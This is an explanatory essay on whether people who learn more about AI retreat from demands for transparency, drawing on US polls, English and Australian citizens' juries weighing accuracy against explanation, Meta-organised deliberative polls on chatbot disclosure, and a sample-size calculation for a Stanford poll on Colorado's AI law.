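# Why informed publics sometimes retreat from demands for AI transparency

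## What does AI transparency mean, and what would count as a retreat from it?

AI transparency means giving people outside an organisation information about the AI systems it builds or uses. This can range from a notice that a computer program wrote a letter to the complete source code of a model. The law already requires some disclosure. US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse somebody a loan, and in September 2025 California enacted a transparency law for the developers of the most advanced models.

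Most people want more AI transparency. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 US adults, found that 89% favoured making AI companies publish the results of their safety tests. Yet two citizens' juries in England, small groups of ordinary people who heard witnesses for several days and then voted, preferred a highly accurate medical system that did not explain its decisions. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues reported in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) that the majorities were 86% in a stroke case and 92% in a kidney case.

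The two results are too different to show that people want less transparency once they learn about its drawbacks. The poll was about making test results public, and it mentioned no drawback. The jurors were weighing explanations for individual patients, and the system with the fullest explanations was also the least accurate. Neither study compared the same people's answers to the same question before and after they had learned something.

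### What an organisation can disclose, and to whom

Writers on AI transparency use the same words for different things. Van der Veer and colleagues note that "explainability" can refer to how a system uses data, access to its source code, or whether a person can contest its decision. Disclosure is the broadest term and covers giving any information about an AI system to someone outside the organisation that makes or uses it.

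Two examples help to separate the parts of AI transparency. In the first, a bank scores loan applications with software it bought from another company. The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system, often one that somebody else built, to make or support decisions. In the second, a company trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. That company is a frontier developer.

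| Kind of information | The bank's lending system | The frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | A notice that software scored the application | A notice that a customer is chatting with a model |
| Reasons for one decision | Why the bank refused this applicant | Why the model declined a particular request |
| Purpose and data | What the score predicts, and which personal details go into it | Intended uses, and the sources of the training data |
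| Test results and incidents | Error rates, and refusal rates by race or sex | Results of safety tests, and reports of dangerous failures |
| Code and weights | The scoring formula and the program that runs it | The source code, and the numbers that the model learned in training |

A system's model internals are its code, weights and other inner workings. They are easily confused with an explanation, which is an account, for the person affected, of why the system reached a particular decision. On its page about the English juries, HeRC, a health-data research centre in Manchester, described an explanation as something that would let a person understand a decision, and possibly contest it, without mastering the technicalities. For example, a loan applicant has an explanation if she learns that she was refused because her debts are too large for her income. The scoring program's weights would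 not tell her this in a form she could use, and the bank could explain every refusal without revealing any code.

Each kind of information can also go to different audiences. The bank might give its error rates to the public, the applicant, an independent auditor, or a regulator. A frontier developer might publish a summary of its safety tests but show the full results, including the prompts that drew out dangerous answers, only to outside evaluators. Giving different audiences different amounts of information is called tiered disclosure.

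Polls have found large majorities for many of these combinations. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that 83% of 1,601 Californians thought companies should have to tell affected people what types and sources of personal information an automated system analyses in decisions such as loans. In May 2026 The Leadership Conference, a US civil-rights coalition, found that 75% of adults favoured making companies prove that the AI they use for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. This is a demand for test results, though the wording doesn't specify who would receive the proof. Verasight found that 89% supported having independent evaluators review the most powerful models, the same share that supported publishing safety tests. In a University of Maryland survey, 74% of respondents wanted companies to disclose information to the government. Each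 of these views supports transparency in some sense, but a person could hold any one of them without the others.

### Four meanings of retreat

Suppose that 80% of a group want a bank to tell every refused applicant why they were refused. The group then spends a weekend with lenders, programmers and consumer advocates, and afterwards 60% want the same rule. Since the people and the rule are the same, some of the group have changed their minds about disclosure itself.

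Now suppose the bank offers the group a choice between two scoring systems, one that gives reasons and one that makes fewer mistakes, and most of them choose the more accurate one. They have ranked accuracy above reasons because they had to choose. They may still value reasons as much as before, and would take both if they could.

Polling on a different AI question suggests how far a ranking can move without anyone changing their mind. Most items in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an advocacy group's poll of likely US voters, set each option against its strongest objection. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose a ban, compared with 38% when the data centre came with mandatory safeguards. Because the alternative had improved, support for a ban could fall nineteen points without respondents learning anything new about data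 centres.

The group might also decide that an auditor should see the bank's refusal rates by race, and that the public need not. They still want disclosure, but to fewer people. This case is slippery, because a pollster who asks only about publication will record it as a fall in support. It takes a further question about auditors or regulators to find out whether the demand has shrunk or merely moved. (For a journalist who wanted the figures, of course, the loss is real either way.)

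Some people support a disclosure rule without intending to read what is disclosed. A borrower may never open the bank's report on its error rates and still be glad that consumer groups do. People's own demand for information can even fall as they learn more. In an experiment on AI explanations described by Harvard University, the amount people would pay for an explanation dropped by 25.6% after they received other information about the same case, although combining the two would have helped them judge it. That amount measures what an explanation is worth to one person, and the same person could still think the law should require it.

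Of these, only a fall in support for the same measure means that people have changed their minds about disclosure. The others can still matter to a legislator. If people reliably choose accuracy whenever it conflicts with explanation, a law that requires explanations no matter how much accuracy is lost goes against their wishes, even if none of them values explanations less than before.

### What each kind of study can detect

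A citizens' jury usually has 12 to 24 members, according to WEH's *Debating Data*, a report from an Oxford ethics centre. The organisers choose people who together resemble the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. Witnesses present evidence, some neutrally and some as advocates. The jurors question them, argue in small groups and vote. The English juries had 18 members each, from a pool of 451 applicants, and an independent panel checked the materials for bias. The method is attractive because jurors spend five days on a policy question, which few members of the public do. Its drawback is that juries are small, so one person switching sides in a jury of 18 moves the result by more than five percentage points.

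Juries often vote only at the end, so their votes cannot show whether jurors changed their minds. The English organisers did ask a question beforehand about how comfortable people felt with fully automated decisions, but it did not mention explanations. The final votes therefore show how informed jurors ranked accuracy and explanation, but not whether any juror's view had changed. Juries can also measure views earlier. HeRC lists results from questionnaires at both the start and the end of two juries on health data in 2016.

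A deliberative poll includes the earlier measurement needed to identify a retreat. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s, and *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes its steps. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups, let them question competing experts, and then survey them again. If both surveys include a question about publishing a frontier developer's safety tests, a lower result in the second means that support for that measure fell.

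The organisers also need a control group that answers both surveys but doesn't deliberate, so they can tell how much of the fall in support is due to deliberation. If support drops by ten points among participants and by four among the controls, perhaps because of something in the news, deliberation accounts for six of the ten points.

An experiment by Hewitt and colleagues illustrates how subtracting the control group's change can alter a conclusion. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans chatted with AI models. About three-quarters discussed a policy question, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. Half of the policy topics concerned chatbots, so merely using one might have altered people's views. Participants' opinions were further apart after the policy chats than before, and that change was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not.

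An informed survey is simpler than a jury. Respondents read background and arguments on both sides, then answer without meeting anyone. The survey can reach far more people, and researchers can ask separately about disclosure to the public, auditors and regulators, so it is well suited to finding out whether people prefer a narrower audience. But on its own it measures support only once, as a jury's final vote does. To detect a fall in support, researchers must also ask the question before the briefing, or ask a random part of the sample that gets no briefing. Comparing the result with another organisation's ordinary poll gives weaker evidence, because the wording and the sample usually differ too.

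*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies in which 2,475 people read short definitions and descriptions of AI uses. In one study, 261 Americans rated how important it was for a system to be explainable, on a scale from 1 to 5, for systems that were between 60% and 90% accurate. The average rating was at least 3.72 at every level of accuracy, above the midpoint of "moderately important". Other participants used a slider that ran from a completely accurate system that nobody could explain to a completely explainable system with no accuracy. On average, they set it closer to the accurate system.

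They favored accuracy even more when the stakes were high, which is also when people had rated explanations most important, although in the largest study, of 1,344 people, the effect of stakes was extremely small. The researchers suspect that their wording made accuracy more appealing, because they had defined it in terms of making fewer mistakes. Even so, people who valued explanations highly gave them up when they had to choose, without hearing an expert or talking to anybody. This design can show that people rank explanations below accuracy. Experimenters can also measure how much people personally want the information by attaching a price to it, as in the experiment that Harvard describes.

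### Opinion before any briefing

Verasight's poll of 18 and 19 June 2026 is a usable starting point for frontier models because it specifies both a measure and an audience. Verasight asked to what extent people supported or opposed several regulations, including "Requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most capable systems. On that measure, 55% were strongly in favour, 34% in favour, 8% opposed and 3% strongly opposed. The published results list no "don't know" answer, and the question mentions no downside for safety, trade or anything else. When the same survey asked whether people trusted the US government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% chose an option saying they were not familiar enough with the situation. Some of the 89% support for disclosure is therefore probably a first reaction.

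Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 US adults in March, asked whether businesses "are doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, or not". Of those polled, 76% said businesses were not doing enough and 12% said they were. Majorities of both Democrats (84%) and Republicans (67%) said businesses were not doing enough. The question measures discontent with companies in general. It was not about a specific rule, so the results cannot show that people have retreated from one.

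The nearest baseline for explanations of individual decisions is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents. Respondents were first told that AI is often meant to be faster and more accurate than a human, but that it may not always be possible to explain how it made a decision. Of those who answered, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation.

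The gap between the survey's 8% and the jurors' 86% and 92% is weak evidence of a change in opinion, because different people answered and the survey came more than five years after the juries. The survey also asked about automated decisions in general and gave no accuracy figures, while the jurors considered specific cases, a stroke and a kidney transplant. Part of the gap may well come from the form of the question, since Nussberger and colleagues' participants leaned towards accuracy without hearing any witnesses.

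## Do citizens' juries give up explanations for accuracy?

Two English juries chose accuracy over explanations in medicine, but most jurors would not do so in hiring or policing. The juries met in Coventry and Manchester in February 2019. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, commissioned them jointly with a patient-safety research centre in Manchester. The government had asked the ICO to help write guidance on explaining AI decisions, and it needed to know how much people valued explanations when providing them made AI less accurate.

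### The choice and the votes

On the first two days, the 36 jurors heard four experts. One explained why accuracy and explanation can conflict, and one covered the law. The other two were advocates, Andre Freitas for accuracy and Alan Winfield for explanations. The jurors then spent two days on four scenarios: a hospital diagnosing strokes, the health service matching donated kidneys with patients, a company shortlisting job applicants, and a police force deciding which offenders to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

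In every scenario the organisation had to pick one of three systems. System A was an expert system, a program that follows explicit rules. It was 75% accurate, and people could trace all of its reasoning. System B was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It was 85% accurate, and people could find out which variables mattered but not how. System C used deep learning, was 95% accurate and gave no explanation. Van der Veer and colleagues described A as worse than a human expert, B as equal to one and C as better.

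| Scenario | A: full explanation, 75% accurate | B: partial explanation, 85% accurate | C: no explanation, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 (0%) | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) |
| Kidney matching | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) |
| Job shortlisting | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) |
| Rehabilitation or prosecution | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

The medical votes were lopsided in both cities. No system won a majority in the policing vote, but 28 of the 36 jurors wanted at least a partial explanation, and 15 of them accepted a system that was wrong one time in four to get a full one. The two juries disagreed on hiring. Manchester's jurors split evenly, six for each system, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the compromise, system B, so its overall majority depended on Coventry's votes.

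Jurors also rated how important it was for the person affected to get an explanation. In the stroke case, 25 of the 36 said it was not very important or not at all important, so most of them felt they were giving up little. In the kidney case, 13 jurors thought an explanation was at least fairly important, but only three voted for a system that offered one. At least ten jurors therefore retreated from explanations they valued to get more accurate matches.

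### Why jurors treated the cases differently

In the medical cases, jurors mostly thought the patient could do little with an explanation. One group in Coventry compared a kidney match to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors pointed out that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Some added that patients could not change the factors behind the decision, according to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019). But accuracy had obvious value, because a bad match leaves one patient with a failed transplant and wastes a kidney that might have saved someone else.

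Some jurors were uneasy about giving up explanations for accuracy. One feared that because the machine was almost always right, doctors would learn to follow it even when it was wrong. Others asked who would be responsible if the unexplained system made a fatal mistake.

For job applicants and offenders, an explanation was something they could act on. A rejected applicant could find out what to improve, and an offender could see what to work on during rehabilitation. Either could challenge a mistake. Jurors also wanted explanations so that people could check these systems for bias, which worried them much less in medicine. (A few took the opposite view and thought that system C would remove the prejudices of individual police officers.)

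Jurors were also less impressed by the accuracy figure. Many saw no single "best person for the job", and one juror wrote of the policing case that "Accuracy is less important because the data [are] so subjective anyway". This helps explain the split. Doctors can usually establish later whether a patient really had a stroke, so "95% accurate" has a clear meaning. A hiring system's accuracy only measures how well it agrees with somebody's idea of a good employee, and if past managers were biased, a system could score 95% by copying them.

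On the last day, the organisers asked about AI decisions in general. No juror concluded that every context required an explanation, and only one thought an AI system should explain itself where a human normally would not. Most jurors were in effect holding AI to the standard that already applied to people. They would presumably expect more explanation from medical AI if doctors habitually explained more.

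Van der Veer and colleagues sorted the jurors' reasons into nine subthemes. Three were about accuracy: its effect on individuals, its effect on society, and efficiency. Three were about explanation: what individuals could learn from it, what society could learn, and whether people could find and correct bias. The last three were about trust: fairness, how the decision reaches the person, and who is accountable for it.

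Companies and governments often argue that releasing information about AI would let people game the system, be useless to those who received it, expose trade secrets, or endanger security. None of the nine subthemes covers gaming, trade secrets or security. Some jurors raised a concern similar to the one about usefulness, as they thought people would not understand an explanation or would get it at a bad moment. Several also mentioned the cost of providing explanations, mainly where public money was involved.

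A few weeks later, in March 2019, the ICO discussed the juries' findings at three roundtables with data scientists, executives, lawyers and others, most of them from the private sector. Some participants raised new concerns, warning that detailed explanations could reveal commercially sensitive material or help people exploit a system.

The jurors' silence on these points doesn't mean they rejected them, because the organisers asked about only one drawback of explanations, lost accuracy, and chose witnesses to match. If a witness had described applicants tailoring their CVs to the software, some jurors might have changed their votes on hiring. Instead, jurors saw it as a benefit of explanations that people would change their behaviour in response. The juries can't support a claim that informed people accept secrecy for the sake of trade secrets or security, because nobody asked the jurors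 to.

### How far the design shaped the result

The organisers made up the accuracy figures. They wanted clear choices that were the same in every scenario, and did not try to match the performance of real systems. In 100 cases, system A makes 25 mistakes and system C makes five. Someone who refuses to accept 20 extra misdiagnoses for the sake of an explanation might accept one or two. The medical votes therefore show only that these jurors thought explanations were worth less than 20 extra misdiagnoses in 100 cases. That is little help to a hospital choosing between systems that are 93% and 95% accurate.

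The made-up figures cannot explain the difference between medicine and policing, though, because they were identical in both. The choice of witnesses is more likely to have skewed the comparison. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker at a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal-justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. No rejected applicant or offender described what it was like to get a decision without reasons. I suspect such a witness would have widened the gap between the scenarios, but we can't check this from the juries' results.

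The ICO itself also noted that the materials included little information about how robust the accurate systems were, and that the questions may have led jurors to think about the majority who get a correct decision. Some roundtable participants wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had pictured themselves as the patient with the wrong diagnosis.

Recruitment was less random than the phrase "random selection" suggests. The Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the citizens' jury and helped to run these two, uses that phrase on its project page, but the same page describes advertisements, and 32 of the 36 jurors came through a job website. Many of them may have been looking for work, which would have made the hiring scenario more relevant to them than to most people. Still, before selection, 64% of the jurors said they were uncomfortable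 with fully automated decisions, the same share as in a national survey, so the juries weren't weighted towards AI enthusiasts.

HeRC reports that jurors arrived worried about job losses, hacking and robots taking over, and came to see benefits such as fewer human errors. They seem to have become more positive about AI in general over the week, but because they voted only at the end, nobody can tell whether their views on explanations also changed.

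### The same choice without a jury

Giving the same choice to people who have heard no witnesses can help show what the jury setting contributed. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) did almost exactly this in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*. They asked 468 people online to choose a system on behalf of an organisation, with the same three accuracy levels and the same full, partial or absent transparency. Each person saw one setting (diagnosing an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice) and spent about seven minutes on the exercise.

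Medicine again stood out, with the odds of preferring a more accurate system about 1.9 times as high as in hiring or credit scoring and about 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. But the preference there was far weaker than the juries'. The researchers' statistical model implies that roughly 36% to 50% of the medical group chose the unexplained system, depending on how the task was worded, compared with 86% and 92% of the jurors. In hiring and criminal justice, the model implies 23% to 38%, close to the juries' 25% and 22%.

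The juries therefore look ordinary on hiring and policing but extreme on medicine. Five days of evidence may have pushed jurors towards accuracy in the medical cases. The difference in diseases may also have contributed, since jurors considered stroke, which is an emergency, while the online participants considered a patient's risk of developing an eye condition.

The experiment also tested for a framing effect. Half the participants read about accuracy rates and half about error rates, and the difference had no significant effect on which system they chose. This makes it less likely that the word "accurate" explains the choices, though it doesn't show what jurors would have chosen if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

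In the slider experiments by Nussberger and colleagues, the average lean towards accuracy was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, so many participants must have leaned the other way. Their finding that high stakes strengthen the preference for accuracy fits the stroke vote but not the policing vote, where the stakes were also high and most jurors wanted explanations. The jurors' own reasons, about bias and what a person can do with an explanation, fit both votes.

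Some results from choice experiments contradict the juries. In these experiments, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much weight each feature carries. In *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a German study of skin-cancer apps by Haggenmüller and colleagues, explainability carried 26.6% of the weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, at 29.5% to 16.0%.

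Those percentages need careful reading because a feature's weight depends on the range of options the researchers offer. If every app in an experiment is between 90% and 92% accurate, accuracy will hardly affect anybody's choice, so it will look unimportant even if people care about it a great deal. The juries had the reverse problem, because their options differed so much in accuracy that it was hard to ignore.

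*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments on medical AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI that these experiments covered, which supports the jurors' ordering more often than not.

Some surveys have found strong support for explainable medical AI. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries and found that they preferred explainable systems and wanted physicians to lead decisions. The hospitals surveyed whichever patients were available, so the sample is not representative. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them to give up accuracy for it. Physicians also have their own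 reason to want explanations, because they may have to answer for a decision a machine recommended.

Outside medicine, people will pay for explanations, but often not much. *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022) reports a choice experiment on personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 Germans. They valued explanations, but a minor cost cancelled out that value. Japanese consumers choosing between AI assistants cared more about transparency than performance, according to Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024). People probably trade performance for explanations at different rates in medicine and in choosing assistants, because a worse stroke diagnosis can kill, while a slightly worse assistant is a nuisance.

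### Is the trade-off real?

The juries and most of these experiments rest on the assumption that explanations reduce accuracy. If that assumption is wrong, the jurors gained no accuracy by giving up explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a version of this objection in 2019, arguing that simple models can often be as accurate as complex ones and that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand from the start.

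The objection is strongest where a decision depends on a modest number of meaningful facts. A lender might predict repayment from income, debts and past defaults. If a short formula does this as well as a deep-learning system, the lender can give applicants reasons for its decisions without losing accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that some problems in medicine also do not need a complex model and so involve no trade-off.

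Organisations can also exaggerate how complex their systems are. Nussberger and colleagues describe a hospital vaccine scheme that put administrators ahead of frontline staff during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. At the ICO's roundtables, some participants said that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacles were cost and staff time.

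The reply is that simple models don't work well for some tasks. Diagnosing disease from a photograph of a retina, for example, depends on patterns across many pixels, which can't be reduced to a short list of facts to feed into a formula. Deep learning is good at finding such patterns because it isn't limited to rules that a person could follow. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 25 studies in which deep-learning systems diagnosed medical images as well as health professionals did. For tasks like this, insisting on a simple model could mean more missed diagnoses. Some writers have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024) set out to rebut that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

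A developer could instead keep the complex model and add a second program that explains the model's decisions afterwards. This helps, but Hunsicker and colleagues note that such explanations need checking themselves and may not generalise to how the system decides in other cases. A patient could receive a clear, plausible explanation that is wrong about why the model flagged her scan.

Accuracy without understanding also has risks, which Nussberger and colleagues discuss using the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt". A drug can work well for years before anyone knows why, and then prove dangerous when combined with another drug. Medical AI could fail in a similar way if a hospital used one unexplained system to diagnose patients and another to decide who gets scarce treatment.

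The dispute weakens the jury findings less than it first seems to. Hiring and policing decisions usually rest on records of a person's history, a kind of data on which simple models often do well, and most jurors kept at least some explanation in those cases. They gave up explanations for stroke diagnosis, which can depend on brain scans, where accuracy and explanation are more likely to conflict. Kidney matching is the exception. It relies largely on recorded measurements such as blood and tissue type, so a simple model might have come close to system C, and the 92% may have given up explanations that a real hospital could keep.

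Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set rules on explanation separately for each field rather than create a universal right. That follows from the votes, but the dispute over the trade-off suggests a condition. A hospital that wants to use an unexplained system should first have to show that an explainable one performs worse. Otherwise, it could cite the preference jurors expressed about a 20-point gap in accuracy to justify secrecy where no gap exists.

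### What an Australian jury asked for

The English jurors could choose system C only because somebody had told them it was 95% accurate. Giving up an explanation of each decision made them depend more on another kind of disclosure, the results of tests. The ICO similarly suggested that people who don't want to work through an explanation may still want to know whether someone has verified the system and found it safe.

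An Australian jury asked for that kind of information and more. For *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (2024), Carter, Aquino and colleagues brought together 30 adults in March and April 2023 to consider when the health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Recruiters invited 6,000 randomly chosen households and selected jurors from the 109 eligible people who replied. The jurors spent 15 days learning and talking online, then three days together in Sydney, where 28 of them wrote the final recommendations.

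The jurors agreed unanimously that anyone submitting an AI system to the regulator should have to disclose its purpose, how well it works, its training data, and its flaws and limitations. They also wanted mandatory reporting of bad outcomes and misuse, and a rule that AI must perform at least as well as current practice. Another unanimous recommendation was to "encourage and consider" free and open-source software, partly so that the technology would be "transparent in its inner workings".

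This is consistent with the English votes. The Australians were mainly asking for information about systems, much of it for regulators, while the English jurors were deciding whether a patient needed reasons for one diagnosis. Nobody told the Australians that openness would reduce accuracy, so they could ask for both.

The Australian jury, however, is evidence against the idea that learning about AI makes people content with secrecy. Its members had more time than the English jurors, and they listed commercial ownership that restricts access to information among the risks of medical AI. They also cited security as a reason for open-source software, although companies often cite it as a reason to keep code private. They worded their view of open source cautiously, and they had not heard the strongest case against it. The four expert talks covered how AI works, how screening works, and the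 benefits and the risks of AI in health care, but none was devoted to the commercial or security case for keeping a system closed.

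## How do deliberative polls change views on disclosure?

In the deliberative polls with before-and-after figures on disclosure, people became less willing to let AI products withhold information from them, but they wanted a chatbot to tell them less often that it was a machine. Unlike the English juries' final votes, these polls can show whether people changed their minds. However, nearly all the questions were about notice and consent in consumer products, and Meta, which makes chatbots and smart glasses, helped to organise most of the polls.

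### What people wanted chatbots to tell them

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest figures. Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals on how AI chatbots should behave, and another 1,108 formed the control group.

One question was how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot. Each person could choose only one answer.

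| Preferred notice (% before → after) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every reply | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| Periodically | 19 → 22 | 27 → 35 | 29 → 43 | 27 → 37 |
| When the user first registers | 37 → 43 | 47 → 49 | 39 → 45 | 30 → 39 |
| No need for a notice | 12 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 6 → 3 |

After deliberating, people preferred less frequent notices, but more of them wanted a notice at some point. That share rose from 84% to about 92% in Brazil and by three or four percentage points in the other countries. In Spain and the US, support for a notice at every reply fell so sharply that anyone who polled only on that option would have seen a collapse in support for transparency. People may simply find repeated notices tedious, since they add no information.

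Participants also considered whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service, and whether chatbots should seem as human as possible. They considered each practice both when the user knows about it and when the user does not.

| Proposal (% in favour, before → after) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past chats, even if the user doesn't know | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
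| Use past chats if the user knows | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
| Use past chats if the user knows and can see and delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Seem human, even if the user doesn't know | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| Seem human if the user knows | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |

Before deliberation, American support for using people's chats was 23.5 points higher if users were told. Afterwards the gap was 40.5 points, and it also widened in the other three countries. In Brazil, average support for using chats without the user's knowledge fell by 1.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10, after Chang and colleagues subtracted the change in the control group. This was the largest effect of any proposal there. Support fell even though the proposal stated that using past chats would "offer the best user experience" and mentioned no drawbacks.

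Disclosure did not make every use of chatbots acceptable to most participants. After deliberating, only about 37% in each country thought informed users should be free to use chatbots however they liked, including for romantic relationships. In Brazil, support for letting chatbots say offensive things to informed users fell from 56% to 50%.

Views on whether people should tell each other about using a chatbot changed less. Participants placed themselves on a scale between the view that people may use a chatbot's help in a relationship only if the other person knows and the view that they may use it regardless. The share who wanted the other person to know rose in Brazil and Spain, hardly changed in the US and fell from 72% to 70% in Germany, a change small enough to be chance.

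The comparison with the control group is imperfect. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which analyses data from this and two other polls, confirms that the organisers assigned people to the two groups at random. However, only 39% of those invited to deliberate did so, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. The participants may therefore have been unusually keen, although everyone in both groups had expressed interest in taking part.

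The two groups' opening views were similar in most countries. Germany was the exception, with significant differences on 13 of 36 proposals. In the US they differed significantly on only one, and unluckily it was the question about notices. American participants had started out wanting more frequent notices than the controls did, so part of their later fall could be a drift back towards ordinary opinion. Spain had no such gap at the start and shows an even larger fall, which makes it the better evidence that deliberation put people off constant notices. (The average scores for this question match the percentages only if "don't know" counts as a step beyond "no need", so the percentages are the safer guide.)

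### What the later forums add

Three later forums asked about newer products and found similar preferences. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises an October 2024 forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, and about 1,000 others served as controls. Most participants valued transparency and consent. They were less comfortable with an agent completing tasks on its own if it did not make clear what it was doing, and they wanted to know when an agent was responding to their emotions.

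They also preferred to make active choices about what an agent remembered, rather than have it remember by default or ask them only once. This is compatible with the move away from constant notices in 2023, because being asked again about memory lets people change their minds, while repeated notices that they are talking to a chatbot give them nothing to decide. The summary reports participants' final views on these proposals but not how much those views had changed, so it shows that informed people wanted transparency, but not that deliberation increased their support for it.

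In November 2025, 503 people in the US and India discussed how much AI agents should do on their own. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants "consistently prioritized being informed when interacting with an AI agent". They were wary of using agents for complex medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the agent protected their privacy and needed their final approval. An approval step is partly a form of disclosure, since an agent can't sensibly ask permission without saying what it is about to do.

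Meta gives no percentages for these findings. *People Shaping AI*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's account of the forum, describes the same caution and interest in safeguards. On transparency, it says only that the discussions pointed to the importance of transparency and education for building trust. The specific finding that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent therefore comes only from Meta, which makes such agents.

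The third forum, also in November 2025, was about AI wearables such as glasses with a camera and an assistant. Its questions were mostly about control. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that among the 319 American participants, support for processing and recording only when the wearer directs it rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Some of both increases came from people who had no opinion at the start, as the "don't know" share on each question fell by eight or nine points.

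Support for a middle option, in which the glasses would choose what to record but ask the wearer first, was 41% before deliberation and 46% after, and the change in its average score was not significant. Participants preferred deciding for themselves to answering a stream of requests, much as the 2023 participants had preferred fewer notices. Indian participants also strongly supported user control, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

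These views concern consent and bear on disclosure only indirectly. A wearer who controls the camera knows when it is recording, but people nearby may not. Participants raised this problem themselves, and some said constant recording would disrespect people who did not want to be filmed, but the three recording proposals covered only the wearer's choices.

The Americans in the wearables forum learned definitions better than mechanisms. The share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who could say what kinds of data language models are trained on barely changed, from 12% to 13%. So the forum shows what people want after debating a product's pros and cons, which is different from what they would want if they understood how the models worked.

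### How large a change could a poll on legal duties detect?

A poll about a real disclosure law would be more useful to legislators than one about chatbot notices. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a poll that Stanford ran in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI act. The poll covered systems that make predictions and decisions about people, such as a bank's lending software, rather than chatbots. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use these systems.

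As first written, Colorado's AI law would have required deployers to notify people before using a high-risk system for an important decision and to explain the decision afterwards, according to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The legislature has since rewritten the law in *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado General Assembly).

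The poll had 202 participants from across the US, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67. Its project page links to a final report but gives no results for any question, so the page provides no evidence on whether support for these duties rose, fell or stayed the same. The group sizes can still be used to estimate how large a change would have to be to distinguish it from chance.

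Suppose that deliberation has no effect, and that 70% of people like the participants and 70% of people like the controls support a duty to explain decisions. The two groups will still differ a little after the event, because each is only a sample. The standard error measures the typical size of that accidental gap. For the national groups it is

√[0.7 × 0.3 × (1/202 + 1/273)] ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 percentage points. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. This requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or 8.3 points. The same calculation for Colorado gives a standard error of 8.5 points and a threshold of 16.6.

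| | National | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and controls | 202 and 273 | 52 and 67 |
| Gap needed for significance | 8.3 points | 16.6 points |
| True effect needed for an 80% chance of detection | 11.9 points | 23.7 points |
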